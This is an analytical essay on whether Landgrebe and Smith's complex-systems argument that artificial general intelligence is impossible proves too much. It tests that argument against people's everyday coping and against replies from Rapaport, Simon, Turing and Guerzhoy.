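# Do complex-systems arguments against machine intelligence prove too much?

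## The claim that complex systems put machine intelligence out of reach

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could match humans across the full range of mental tasks, unlike existing "narrow" programs, which play chess or process insurance claims and do little else. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that nobody will ever build one. They hold that the human brain belongs to a large class of natural systems, called complex systems, that mathematics cannot describe well enough for anyone to reproduce them in software. Some critics reply that people, animals and engineers deal with complex systems every day without such mathematics, so the argument would rule out far too much if it worked.

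Landgrebe and Smith first developed their position by considering language. In *Making AI meaningful again* (2019), they were sceptical of the enthusiasm for deep neural networks. That December, they gave a first version of the impossibility argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and so no program that implements one. Since a machine without the ability to hold a dialogue would not have general intelligence, they concluded that there can be no AGI. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* widened the argument from dialogue to the whole brain. It appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as Hastings notes in *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. Landgrebe and Smith contributed a reply to the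 symposium. A second edition of the book followed in 2025, and in October 2026 they restated their case against newer objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

### The argument in the book's foreword

Landgrebe and Smith's argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* starts from their definition of an AGI as an AI that either has a level of intelligence equal to or greater than that of human beings, or can "cope with problems that arise in the world" around human beings about as adequately as they do. Under the second condition, a machine whose inner workings had nothing in common with a brain would still count as an AGI if it coped with the human world as well as people do.

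The foreword then sets out the argument in seven numbered lines. In plain words:

- A1. To build an AGI, engineers would need technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings. (This follows from the definition.)
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system at work.
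- B1. To write software that emulates the behaviour of a system, engineers need a mathematical model from which they can predict that behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build a mathematical model of this sort for a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. Therefore nobody can write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
- C. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

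The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts A2, B1, B2 and B3 has to accept C. B2, which this report calls "the impossibility premise", makes the argument distinctive. The argument also relies heavily on A2. Since the definition admits machines that merely cope, the authors have to show that no machine could cope except by emulating a brain. They leave this to later chapters, where they consider and reject alternative routes. The computer scientist William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), answers that most AI researchers want something functionally equivalent to human thought and do not want to copy the brain.

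Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. They anticipate the objection that mathematics may change, and reply that the change would have to go further than Newton and Leibniz's invention of the differential calculus. They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance would come. They deny that anyone will ever engineer a machine with even the general cognitive performance of a crow. They accept and welcome narrow AI, which Landgrebe's company sells.

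Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists who take the brain to obey physical law throughout, and their argument does not depend on a soul or anything else outside physics. Nor is it about the speed or memory of computers. They argued in 2026 that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so extra computing power does not help where nobody can construct an adequate model.

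### Logic systems and complex systems

The book, as Rapaport quotes it, defines a system as "a totality of dynamically interrelated elements" together with the process they take part in. People decide where a system begins and ends. In *Ontologies of common sense, physics and mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) use the example of the solar system. An astronomer may count only the planets as its elements, or also their moons, or every piece of debris that the sun's gravity holds.

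A logic system is one whose behaviour we can predict almost exactly using equations and logic. Working engines and computers are examples. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) likens logic systems to clockwork because their boundaries stay fixed and nothing outside interferes with the motion inside. Nearly all logic systems are artificial, though the solar system comes very close to being one if we consider only gravity. Size does not determine whether something is a logic system. In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith classed translation software with hundreds of millions of parameters as a logic system because it is complicated without being complex. They wrote that a nuclear reactor is also a logic system until it gets out of control.

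For complex systems they list seven properties.

1. Evolutionary character: the make-up of the system changes, as a stock market gains and loses companies and its traders invent new kinds of contract.
2. Element-dependent interactions: what happens between two elements depends on what kinds of element they are. When a cell attaches a phosphate group to a protein, the enzyme, the molecule that supplies the phosphate and the protein that receives it all play different parts, whereas Newton's planets differ for the purposes of the theory only in quantities such as mass and velocity.
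3. Force overlay: several physical forces, or several effects of one force, act together, as gravity and the electromagnetic forces between molecules both act on blood in an artery.
4. Non-ergodicity: the average along one history differs from the average over many parallel histories, as in the gamble described below.
5. Drivenness: a supply of energy from outside keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, as food does for an animal.
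6. Context dependence: the system's behaviour, and even its border with its surroundings, shifts with circumstances. A conversation between two people alters when a third walks up and joins in.
7. Chaos: tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. The standard example is the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another.

Landgrebe and Smith and their critics disagree about how many of these properties a complex system must have. The philosopher Jonathan Simon, who reviewed the book and contributed to the symposium, reserves the phrase "fully complex" for systems with all seven. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2024 that one is enough, and that a logic system has none. A double pendulum has only two rods and two joints and no significant evolution, so it is complex by their rule but far from fully complex by Simon's. Their rule therefore extends the impossibility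 premise to far more systems. Their 2026 paper even equates complex systems with all organisms and all of inanimate nature, which is hard to reconcile with what they say elsewhere about the solar system. This breadth gives critics more places to look for counterexamples, in the form of systems that people deal with successfully.

The definition has a second difficulty. The book also describes complex systems as those that "cannot be modelled" in a way that yields predictions reliable enough for technology, and Rapaport has a point when he remarks that this makes them unmodellable almost by definition. If "complex" partly means "impossible to model", B2 is true by definition, but nobody could establish B3, that the brain is complex, without first showing that nobody can model it. A fairer reading defines complex systems by the seven properties. B2 is then a substantial claim, that systems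 with these properties cannot be modelled mathematically, and it needs evidence.

### Non-ergodicity and a losing gamble

Of the seven properties, non-ergodicity carries most of the formal weight in the 2026 paper. Landgrebe and Smith introduce it with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over a great many players, wealth changes in each round by the factor

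½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which is growth of 5%. But a single player who goes on playing meets the two factors about equally often, one after the other, and the growth per round along that player's own history is their geometric mean,

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%.

Two rounds are enough to see where the gap comes from. Suppose four players start with 100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of two tosses. They finish with 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average is 110.25, exactly what two rounds of 5% growth would give, but three of the four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the expected wealth is above 13,000 because a very few players win enormous amounts, while a player with fifty good tosses and fifty bad ones has about half of one unit left.

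The general definition follows the same pattern. Write X(t) for the quantity of interest at time t and E[X] for its average over all the parallel histories. The process is ergodic if the average along a single history,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt,

approaches E[X] as the time T grows without limit. It is non-ergodic if the average along one history settles somewhere else, or never settles. The authors' everyday illustration is a bottle of water at rest in perfect equilibrium, where over time any molecule is as likely to be in one place as in another. Heat or shake the bottle, they say, and this ceases to hold.

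The distinction matters to Landgrebe and Smith because of how machine learning works. A program learns by adjusting its parameters until its average error on past examples is small, and that average is a good guide to later performance only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the cases a machine meets in use will always differ from those in its training, and a small training error doesn't guarantee that it will perform well. They caution that the gamble's rule is simple enough for anyone to calculate both averages, while real complex systems lack its recurrent patterns and, they say, are not tractable in the same way. The gamble therefore explains what "non-ergodic" means, but the impossibility premise needs other support.

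### What a model has to be good enough for

Landgrebe and Smith define a model as a representation in symbols that somebody makes to describe, explain or predict an aspect of reality. The three purposes differ in difficulty. Plain English is enough to describe how a parrot forages, they observe in the book, but predicting what the parrot will do requires a causal model in mathematical form. They claim that no model of a complex system can be both "synoptic" and "adequate". A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or emulate its behaviour. An adequate model is accurate enough for the requirements it was built to meet.

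Whether a model is adequate therefore always depends on the stated requirements. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call a weather forecast a partial emulation of the weather. Such a forecast may be enough for a farmer deciding whether to cut hay tomorrow, but it would be useless to someone who had to know the path of every gust across the field. Neither purpose requires a complete model, one that captures everything that affects the atmosphere's behavior.

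By definition, an AGI must cope with the human world at least as competently as people do. People misjudge one another and crash their cars, so that standard is short of perfection. Rapaport nevertheless reads the book as asking for a perfect emulation, and some of its wording suggests this. He quotes it as stating that, for an AGI that is to take over complex human tasks in natural environments, "inexact predictions are insufficient". The 2024 reply rejected this interpretation and said that perfection played no role in the book's argument. That statement is best taken at face value, but the argument must then show that every obtainable model of the brain falls below the human standard, however far that standard is from perfect.

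Landgrebe and Smith grant that partial models exist, and they count large language models among them, as models of (mostly) correct syntax. But they argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and they point to intoxication, where a partial disturbance is enough to impair the brain. This is a reason to doubt that a fragment of a brain model would behave like a person. It does not settle how much a modeller could leave out before performance dropped below the human level.

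### Three senses of "impossible"

The book distinguishes technical, physical and mathematical impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology does not allow it. The authors' example is controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output. Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. For this they cite the scallop theorem, according to which a swimmer that can only open and close like a scallop makes no net progress in a very viscous fluid. Mathematical impossibility means that a precisely specified problem has no solution, whatever data, machines or talent are available. Their main example is the halting problem, since no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

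Landgrebe and Smith chiefly claim that machine intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they describe the obstacle as a priori. Alan Turing settled the halting problem with a proof in the 1930s. To support B2, their book instead surveys the available methods of modelling, from neural networks to models of evolutionary processes and of entropy, and gives reasons why each fails on complex systems. They are confident that the same reasons will apply to any method invented later. Rapaport objects that they assert a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof, and he collects passages in which they speak only of "existing" or "known" mathematics. A survey of known methods supports the weaker conclusion that nobody has a suitable model or knows how to get one.

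Landgrebe and Smith move some way in this direction in their 2026 paper. They argue there that models of complex systems have an "in-practice unobtainability" because nobody can obtain the equations, the parameters and the starting conditions, which for a human brain would include the quantum state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. They do not claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if its equations were known. On this version of the argument, the limit is on what investigators can find out and express mathematically, and it constrains engineers who need a model to build from. They do not extend it to brains, which in their view respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation.

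## How to test whether an argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if its premises would also establish something we know to be false. When that happens, either a premise is false or the reasoning is invalid, even if nobody can yet say where the mistake lies. The classic example is an exchange between two eleventh-century monks. Anselm defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. Suppose, he argued, that God existed only in people's minds. We can conceive of God existing in reality, which is greater than existing in the mind alone, so we could conceive of something greater than God. That contradicts the definition, so God must exist in reality.

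Gaunilo tested Anselm's argument for God's existence by applying it to an island. He described a Lost Island that surpasses every other land in riches and delights. If it existed only in the mind, any real land would be greater, which contradicts the description. By this reasoning, the Lost Island must exist. Gaunilo thought it would be foolish to offer or accept this as proof.

Jeff Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, compares Anselm's argument for God with Gaunilo's parallel argument for a greatest possible island, premise by premise, and finds their logic identical. If the parallel holds, Anselm's argument has a flaw, but the parallel doesn't show where the flaw is, which Speaks finds a little unsatisfying. Anyone who wants to keep Anselm's argument must find a difference between God and islands that makes one of Gaunilo's premises false. Perhaps the idea of a greatest possible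 island is incoherent, since an island could always have one more palm tree, while the idea of a greatest possible being is not. Then Gaunilo's island cannot exist even in the mind, and the parody fails.

The test has four steps:

1. State the premises in general form, leaving out the particular conclusion that their author wants.
2. Find another case that falls under them.
3. Show that what they imply about this case is false.
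4. Work out which premise has to go, or how its author could narrow it.

The last step usually takes the most work. Anyone can protect an argument from a counterexample by adding an exception ("except for islands"), so a narrowed premise needs a reason that would convince someone who had never heard of the counterexample.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

For Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the test uses four claims:

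- (1) Nobody can have an adequate and synoptic model of a complex system.
- (2) Whoever copes with a system needs an adequate and synoptic model of it.
- (3) People are complex systems.
- (4) People cope with people.

Claim (1) is the impossibility premise. Claim (2) is the modelling requirement. Write C(x) for "x is a complex system", M(a, x) for "a has an adequate and synoptic model of x" and K(a, x) for "a copes with x". Then, for every a and x,

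(1) C(x) → not M(a, x)

(2) K(a, x) → M(a, x)

and from these two it follows that

C(x) → not K(a, x).

In words, nobody copes with any complex system. But Anna copes with her brother Ben, who is a complex system, so at least one of the four claims is false. Claims (3) and (4) only supply the counterexample, so a critic could replace them with any other pair that describes a person or animal coping with a complex system.

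The seven lines of the book's foreword do not include (2), so a critic has to show that Landgrebe and Smith rely on it. Rapaport quotes two passages that come close. In one, they write that every AI agent will have to "cope with a complex-system-generated environment". In the other, they write that computers need mathematical models to compute anything, and that inadequate models of conversation lead to failure. Neither passage states (2), because both are about machines and (2) is about everyone.

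If we give up (1), then adequate and synoptic models of complex systems exist, and perhaps Anna's rough sense of what Ben will do next is one of them. It may well be adequate for getting through a family dinner. But giving up (1) means giving up premise B2 of the foreword, and with it the case against AGI. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that Anna's rough sense is not a model as they define the word, because she has not put it into symbols and no engineer could use it to build a second Ben. That would save (1), but Anna would then be coping without a model, which would make her a counterexample to (2).

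Giving up (3) does not help them either, because people are complex for the same reasons that their brains are, so premise B3 would have to go too. Denying (4) on the grounds that people misread each other, quarrel and go to war would not help, because the definition of AGI takes human performance as its standard. If people do not cope with one another, a machine could match them without coping either.

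Claim (2) is the natural one to drop. With the definitions written out, it implies that a mother who calms her child needs a model from which engineers could build something that behaves like the child. Few people would accept that. Without (2), the other three claims are consistent and the impossibility premise may well be true. But the premise then no longer excludes a machine that copes with people as Anna does, without a model of them. Landgrebe and Smith would have to exclude it by some other means, such as premise A2, that only an emulation of the brain will do.

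They could also keep part of (2) by narrowing it to machines:

(2′) Any machine that copes with a system needs an adequate and synoptic model of it.

This is consistent with (1), (3) and (4), and together with (1) and (3) it implies that no machine copes with people. Landgrebe and Smith need exactly this claim. But so far it is only an exception for humans, and to support it someone has to explain what is special about machines.

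The argument needs a reason that does not apply equally to brains. If past cases are an unreliable guide to new ones, for example, that is a problem for people who learn from experience too. Tasks at which machines still do worse than people are evidence only about existing machines, whereas (2′) is about every machine that anyone could build. Landgrebe and Smith's point that every algorithm implements a mathematical model is more promising. But even if we grant it, they would still have to show that the model inside the machine must be a model of the system the machine deals with. A spam filter computes a mathematical function of the words in an email, and it can work well without any model of the person who sent it.

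### Turing's reply and the argument from materialism

Turing (1950) answered a related argument, which he called the mathematical objection, when he asked whether machines can think. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. Turing had obtained a similar result for digital computers. Even with unlimited storage, each computer will give a wrong answer, or no answer, to some questions about whether a machine of a given description will ever answer "Yes". According to the objection, the human intellect does not have this limitation.

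His short answer was that machines had been shown to have limits, while the claim that the human intellect is free of them had "only been stated, without any sort of proof". He added that the objection shouldn't be dismissed so lightly. When a machine gives a definite answer to its critical question, we know that the answer is wrong, and we feel superior. But he wrote that people often give wrong answers too, and that catching out one machine is not a triumph over all machines at once.

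Turing showed that the objection was missing a step. He did not show that people are subject to these limits, so he did not derive a known falsehood as Gaunilo did. Landgrebe and Smith's critics can make a stronger argument, because the impossibility premise applies to people as well as machines, and people cope despite the disability.

Turing also considered an early argument similar to the one from chaos. The nervous system is continuous, and a small error in estimating the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next, so, the argument goes, a digital machine could never mimic it. Turing agreed that the two kinds of system differ, but replied that an interrogator trying to tell a person from a machine by typed questions could not use the difference. The machine can give suitable answers without predicting what a particular nervous system will do next.

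In 2023, a reader commenting on the Astral Codex Ten review of Landgrebe and Smith's book asked whether the book dealt with the charge that its argument "proves too much." The reader argued that if something is mathematically impossible for a computer, it is also impossible for a human, so wherever humans manage to do something, the question is whether computers can do it too. Other readers disagreed. One wrote that people constantly engage constructively with things that apparently nobody can model mathematically, such as each other. Another pointed out that materialism does not imply that a Turing machine can compute the laws of physics, let alone that a computer of reasonable size could model any given system.

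The point about materialism is correct. The reader who raised the charge moved from "no computer can do this" to "no human can do this", which follows only if computers can do whatever brains can. Materialists may believe that, but materialism doesn't require it. A brain could be entirely physical and still depend on processes that no computer can reproduce. Even if a device with all the abilities of a brain is possible in principle, as one commenter thought materialists must accept, people might not be able to design one.

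A stronger principle, which goes back to the physicist David Deutsch, would close the gap. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Deutsch had to introduce a universal quantum computer because ordinary Turing machines cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If the brain is a finitely realizable physical system, a quantum computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics and does not supply the model of the brain that engineers lack.

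The four claims, however, are not about computability. They conflict even if brains do things that no computer can, because (2) as stated covers everyone who copes, whatever they are made of. So the reply about materialism answers the commenter's version of the objection but not this one. The reply does help Landgrebe and Smith by showing that materialists can consistently hold (2′), but it gives them no reason to think (2′) is true. They could not easily get such a reason from uncomputable physics, since their own argument does not rely on it.

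Their 2026 paper gives a third reply to the argument from physics, and the test applies directly to it. They write that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But a living person is also a single trajectory and has no adequate and synoptic model of an open environment either. An exact simulation of Anna's brain, given a suitable body and senses, should cope with Ben about as well as she does. Requiring the simulation to have a predictive model of its surroundings as well holds it to a standard that nobody applies to Anna.

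### The same test on a mathematical proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to prove formally that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows beyond any feasible amount. Guerzhoy (2024) answered with a proves-too-much test in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

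The proof concerns a learner who receives samples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour. From these the learner must find a program A, of limited length, whose behaviour is human-like more often than chance would make it:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s contains those that count as human-like in situation s, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink, though not too fast, as the size n of the situations grows. Van Rooij and colleagues then take a problem that computer scientists know to be intractable. The task is to decide, from samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does much better than a coin toss. They argue that a fast method for learning human behaviour would also solve this problem, so no such method can exist.

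Guerzhoy observes that we could replace "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but machines have done so since 2012. So either the proof is flawed, or its formal definitions fail to capture what "intractable" means, or machines learned to classify ImageNet although the task is intractable. Guerzhoy rules out the last possibility with an easier task that is clearly tractable, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

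Guerzhoy then finds the mistake, which is that D changes meaning. In the informal part of the paper, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Computer scientists have long known that some functions are unlearnable even though they are easy to compute. Human behaviour, though, is highly structured (people who play chess mostly make legal moves), and a learning method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure might succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has shown human behaviour to be learnable either.

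His case resembles the objection to Landgrebe and Smith because in both, a general premise forbids something that happens every day. He may also have identified a fault that the two arguments share. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that one distribution is difficult because the whole class it belongs to is difficult. Landgrebe and Smith infer from the difficulty of complex systems in general that no model can meet one particular requirement, performing about as well as a person.

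However, the parallel is incomplete. The counterexample to van Rooij and colleagues is machines' success on ImageNet, so they could not answer it by restricting their premises to machines, as Landgrebe and Smith can when the counterexample is human. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof also assumes a fixed distribution from which the learner can draw unlimited samples. Landgrebe and Smith deny that human behaviour has such a distribution, so Guerzhoy's diagnosis does not automatically apply to their argument.

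### What makes a test case fair

A test case must satisfy the argument's premises. Predicting eclipses centuries ahead is not a fair test of an argument about complex systems, because the solar system is very nearly a logic system. Even a complex system may have a regular part, as the sea has tides regular enough for a harbour master to rely on tide tables. In a fair case, success depends on handling the irregular part. People are a safe choice, since Landgrebe and Smith's own argument requires them to be complex.

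A critic can also easily overstate how well the test case succeeds. Simon (2023) asks whether individuals really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and an objection that depended on their doing so would be weak. The critic has to judge the test case by the same human standard that Landgrebe and Smith set for machines. People dealing with other people meet this standard by definition. A crow flying in a gale or an engineer using a rough formula may be doing something impressive, but the critic has to say what would count as success in these cases and why it is comparable to meeting the human standard.

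Whoever succeeds must also lack the kind of model in question. If engineers control a complex system using a model good enough to build from, their success is a counterexample to (1), the impossibility premise. If they have no such model, it is a counterexample to (2) instead. Either result would damage the case against AGI, but a critic has to know which premise failed to tell what Landgrebe and Smith would have to change.

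Critics can also claim too much. If the four claims are inconsistent and (2) is the false one, then one argument against AGI has failed, but AGI might still be impossible for some other reason. Gaunilo, for example, rejected an argument for God's existence but, as a monk, presumably still believed in God.

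## Whether the argument requires a model for coping

The objection works against Landgrebe and Smith only if they rely on the modelling requirement, the claim that coping with a system requires an adequate and synoptic model of it. They never state the claim in that general form. In some places they argue as if it held for machines, and in others they argue without relying on it.

### Two routes in the book

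In the foreword to their book, Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can model the brain. Nothing in the argument's seven lines requires the finished machine to have a model of the weather, the traffic or the person it is talking to. Coping appears only in their definition of AGI, as an alternative to human-level intelligence. They present line A1 as following from that definition, but A1 mentions only technology with an intelligence comparable to ours. Either they count coping at the human level as a kind of comparable intelligence, or they have dropped half of their definition.

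The objection does not apply to this argument. Anna's success with her brother Ben shows that people cope without models, and nothing in the foreword conflicts with that. A critic would instead have to dispute premise A2, that only an emulation of the brain would suffice. Landgrebe and Smith kept the same core argument in the second edition.

Elsewhere in the book, though, Landgrebe and Smith go straight from coping to modelling, without relying on brain emulation. In the introduction, they write that an AGI must cope with the reality in which humans live at least as competently as humans do, and they declare this impossible because the limits of mathematical modelling put an upper bound on what machines can process. In the same chapter they describe *One Boy's Day*, a 1951 record in which the psychologist Roger Barker and a colleague followed a seven-year-old called Raymond through a day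 in a small Kansas town. The record is roughly 450 pages long and ties each thing Raymond did to a particular setting. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that any system that emulates human mental activity must include a subsystem for dealing with all these changing environments, so even an engineer emulating a brain would have to provide for its surroundings.

The passages on coping and prediction that Rapaport quotes come closer to the modelling requirement when taken together. On page 60, Landgrebe and Smith say that every AI agent will have to cope with surroundings produced by complex systems. They reject inexact predictions on page 159, and on page 243 they complain that conversation has no adequate model. They also say there that a program with an inadequate model may fail by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

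Taken together, these passages imply that coping requires good predictions, that good predictions require an adequate model, and that there is no adequate model. But the authors don't connect the passages, which are spread across nearly two hundred pages. The passage on page 60 is only about what an agent has to face. The passage on page 243 comes closest to (2′), the requirement narrowed to machines, because there the authors blame a machine's failure directly on the lack of a model of what it deals with.

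Landgrebe and Smith do not extend this to people. In another passage that Rapaport reproduces, they explain how people understand one another. Speakers share linguistic abilities and background knowledge, the language narrows down what a speaker could mean, and each person interprets the other in light of his or her own intentions. They add that nobody can build mathematical models to predict what will happen in such an exchange. On their account, people succeed at something that nobody can predict. The remark in their 2026 paper that brains respond adequately without preparation supports this reading. So they reject (2) as a claim about everyone, and a critic who attributes that claim to them has misread them.

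### An earlier version, about cars and missiles

Landgrebe and Smith came closest to stating (2′) a year before the book, in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021). They define an agent as an artefact that acts in an open environment on the basis of what it senses. A self-driving car is an agent by this definition, but a driverless airport train on its own closed track is not. They argue that every agent has to cope with an environment that complex systems produce, and that engineers must model an agent before they can build it. This includes specifying how the agent is supposed to interact with its environment, and Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can model that interaction mathematically, either by hand or by machine learning.

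Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this by contrasting a missile-defence system with a self-driving car. The missile-defence system works because Newton's laws describe how the incoming missiles fly. A car driving itself through downtown San Francisco, or the mountains around Lake Tahoe, has no comparable laws to rely on. A flock of birds may fly low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball, or a confused pedestrian may stumble across in dense fog. The car's training data may contain no similar events, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can draw an adequate sample from the processes that produce them.

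The argument uses the word "model" for three different requirements. At first it means a model of the agent, the design from which engineers build it. Then it means a model of how the agent interacts with its surroundings, and in the missile example it means a model of the thing the agent has to deal with. The rule "Brake whenever something unidentified enters the lane" specifies how a car should interact with its surroundings, and an engineer can write it without predicting what any child, ball or bird will do. The rule may well be too crude for city traffic, but the unpredictability of children doesn't show that every such rule is too crude. Landgrebe and Smith would need a separate argument about rules to show that.

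Landgrebe and Smith's latest statement, from 2026, still contains the ambiguity. They write that their central argument concerns models "required to perform cognitive behaviour" in open-ended, non-ergodic environments. These could be models of the brain that performs the behaviour or models of the environments where the behaviour takes place. They need (2′) only on the second reading.

### Simon's Coping Argument

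Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, separates two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work, one about emulating brains and one about coping. To the argument about emulation he replies that engineers could produce another mind of the same general kind without being able to predict everything that one particular brain will do. He traces the argument about coping to the 2021 article, and says that the exact formulation is his own:

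1. There are complex systems that nobody can adequately and synoptically model by computation.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we adequately and synoptically model some of these systems by computation, namely those in our environmental niche.
4. Therefore, our brains are not computers.

"Our brains are computers" here means that computations in the brain explain human-level intelligence. The argument is valid. If our brains were computers, then, since we cope, we would have models of the complex systems around us (by premise 3). But nobody can have such models (by premise 1), so our brains are not computers.

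The Coping Argument starts from nearly the same claims as the proves-too-much objection but reaches the opposite conclusion. The objector treats the fact that people cope as a counterexample to the modelling requirement. In the Coping Argument, that fact is a premise, the requirement applies only to computers, and the conflict between the two is supposed to show that people are not computers. If the premises were true, Landgrebe and Smith would have a good answer to the objection, namely that people cope without models because they are not machines.

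Simon grants premise 1 for the sake of argument, though he thinks one short proof of it in the book "proves too much". He objects that "cope" is ambiguous.

Suppose coping means doing as well as someone who had adequate and synoptic models of the surrounding complex systems. Such a person could make predictions as accurate as necessary and use them to control much of the natural world. Nobody does this. We can't tell whether it will be raining on our street at three o'clock on a day next month, so we pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most people who invest in the stock market fail to beat it. Simon thinks that even the winners of presidential elections are generally muddling along. We do not cope in this sense, so premise 2 is false.

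If coping instead means getting on about as well as people do, premise 2 is true, but it is no longer clear why a computer would need adequate and synoptic models to cope. People rely heavily on simple rules of thumb, whose failures the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky famously studied, and a computer can easily follow such rules. Simon also points out that computation is versatile; one theorem shows, for example, that a neural network can approximate any continuous function. He concludes that in this sense of "cope", premise 3 is false or at least unsupported.

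"Unsupported" is the safer verdict. Simon's evidence that computers could cope as people do is mostly that computation is so widely useful, and that it is hard to name an intellectual ability it could not support at least as well as any alternative we can describe. Landgrebe and Smith answered the appeal to the theorem in 2026. They point out that the theorem shows a suitable network exists for any fixed function on a bounded domain, but not that training on finite data will find it, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't establish premise 3, which the Coping Argument needs.

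Simon's examples also favour his side. People are bad at forecasting next month's weather and beating the market. Landgrebe and Smith prefer examples of things people do well, such as looking after small children in a playground or silencing a heckler with a witty reply. It is less obvious that a few rules of thumb would be enough for these.

### Landgrebe and Smith's answer

In their 2024 reply to the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith disown the Coping Argument and write that their book contains no argument like it. They say there are several reasons for this but give only one, which is that humans, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche. On this point they refer Simon to the German philosophers Max Scheler and Arnold Gehlen. People have what Landgrebe and Smith call objectifying intelligence, which they can apply to any subject, anywhere, in the past, present or future. Landgrebe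 and Smith add that a complex system can obviously have this capability and a computer cannot. For this reason alone, they say, the argument hardly concerns them.

They then turn to the ambiguity in "cope". They restate both halves of Simon's dilemma and answer, "Very well. We agree." In their view, Simon has found a flaw in the argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false. They declare premises 1 and 3 false, for the reasons given in their book. But since the argument is Simon's, they leave it to him to fix, and suggest that he do so by giving up the idea that the brain is some sort of computer. (That can hardly count as a repair, because it is the conclusion of the argument.)

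They are right that the Coping Argument is not the argument of their foreword. But they do not mention the 2021 article where Simon says he found it, and the book's remark about coping with a "complex-system-generated environment" repeats a sentence from that article almost word for word. They also insist in the same reply that people cope, writing that evolution has equipped us to deal with surroundings full of overlapping, constantly changing complex systems.

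The point about niches doesn't affect the argument. Simon mentions the niche only to indicate which complex systems matter. The argument works just as well if we replace "those in our environmental niche" with "those we have to deal with". And if people can apply their intelligence to anything anywhere, there are more such systems.

It is odd that Landgrebe and Smith call premise 1 false, because it looks like their own thesis. In the book's introduction, they say they will defend throughout the claim that synoptic and adequate mathematical models of complex systems are impossible to obtain. Simon's premise 1 is the weaker claim that this is true of some complex systems, so it follows from their thesis. They even rely on premise 1 in their reply, a few sentences before denying it, when they agree that people do not cope in the demanding sense "because there can be no such models".

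This is almost certainly a slip. They probably meant premises 2 and 3, the targets of Simon's dilemma. That doesn't quite fit either, because they maintain in their book that people do cope. Still, it would be unfair to read the sentence as giving up the impossibility premise.

Their rejection of premise 3 is harder to dismiss, because they also accept the reasoning that leads to it. If premise 3 is false in the ordinary sense of "cope", then a brain that was a computer could cope without adequate and synoptic models of its surroundings. So at least one possible computer could cope without them, and (2′) is false. If we take Landgrebe and Smith at their word, they have given up the claim that would protect them from the objection, and their whole case depends on premise A2.

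They may instead reject premise 3 because it begins by supposing that our brains are computers, which they deny, but a conditional can be true even if its "if" clause is false. "If Ben is in Paris, he is in France" is true even when Ben is in Rome. Elsewhere in the reply, they still argue that no machine could mind children or answer a heckler because nobody can build a mathematical model of a complex system. That inference needs either (2′) or A2, and they do not say which. A critic can therefore fairly direct the objection at (2′), which they use in places, as long as the critic doesn't claim that the foreword depends on it.

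### Whether "adequate" means "perfect"

Rapaport explains the error differently. He claims that when Landgrebe and Smith write "adequate" they mean "perfect", so a model they dismiss as inadequate may only be imperfect and still useful. He points out that people also miss puns and respond badly to emergencies when under pressure. Landgrebe and Smith deny the charge and count 33 uses of "perfect" and related words in his essay. They say the real problem is that we have no idea how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness".

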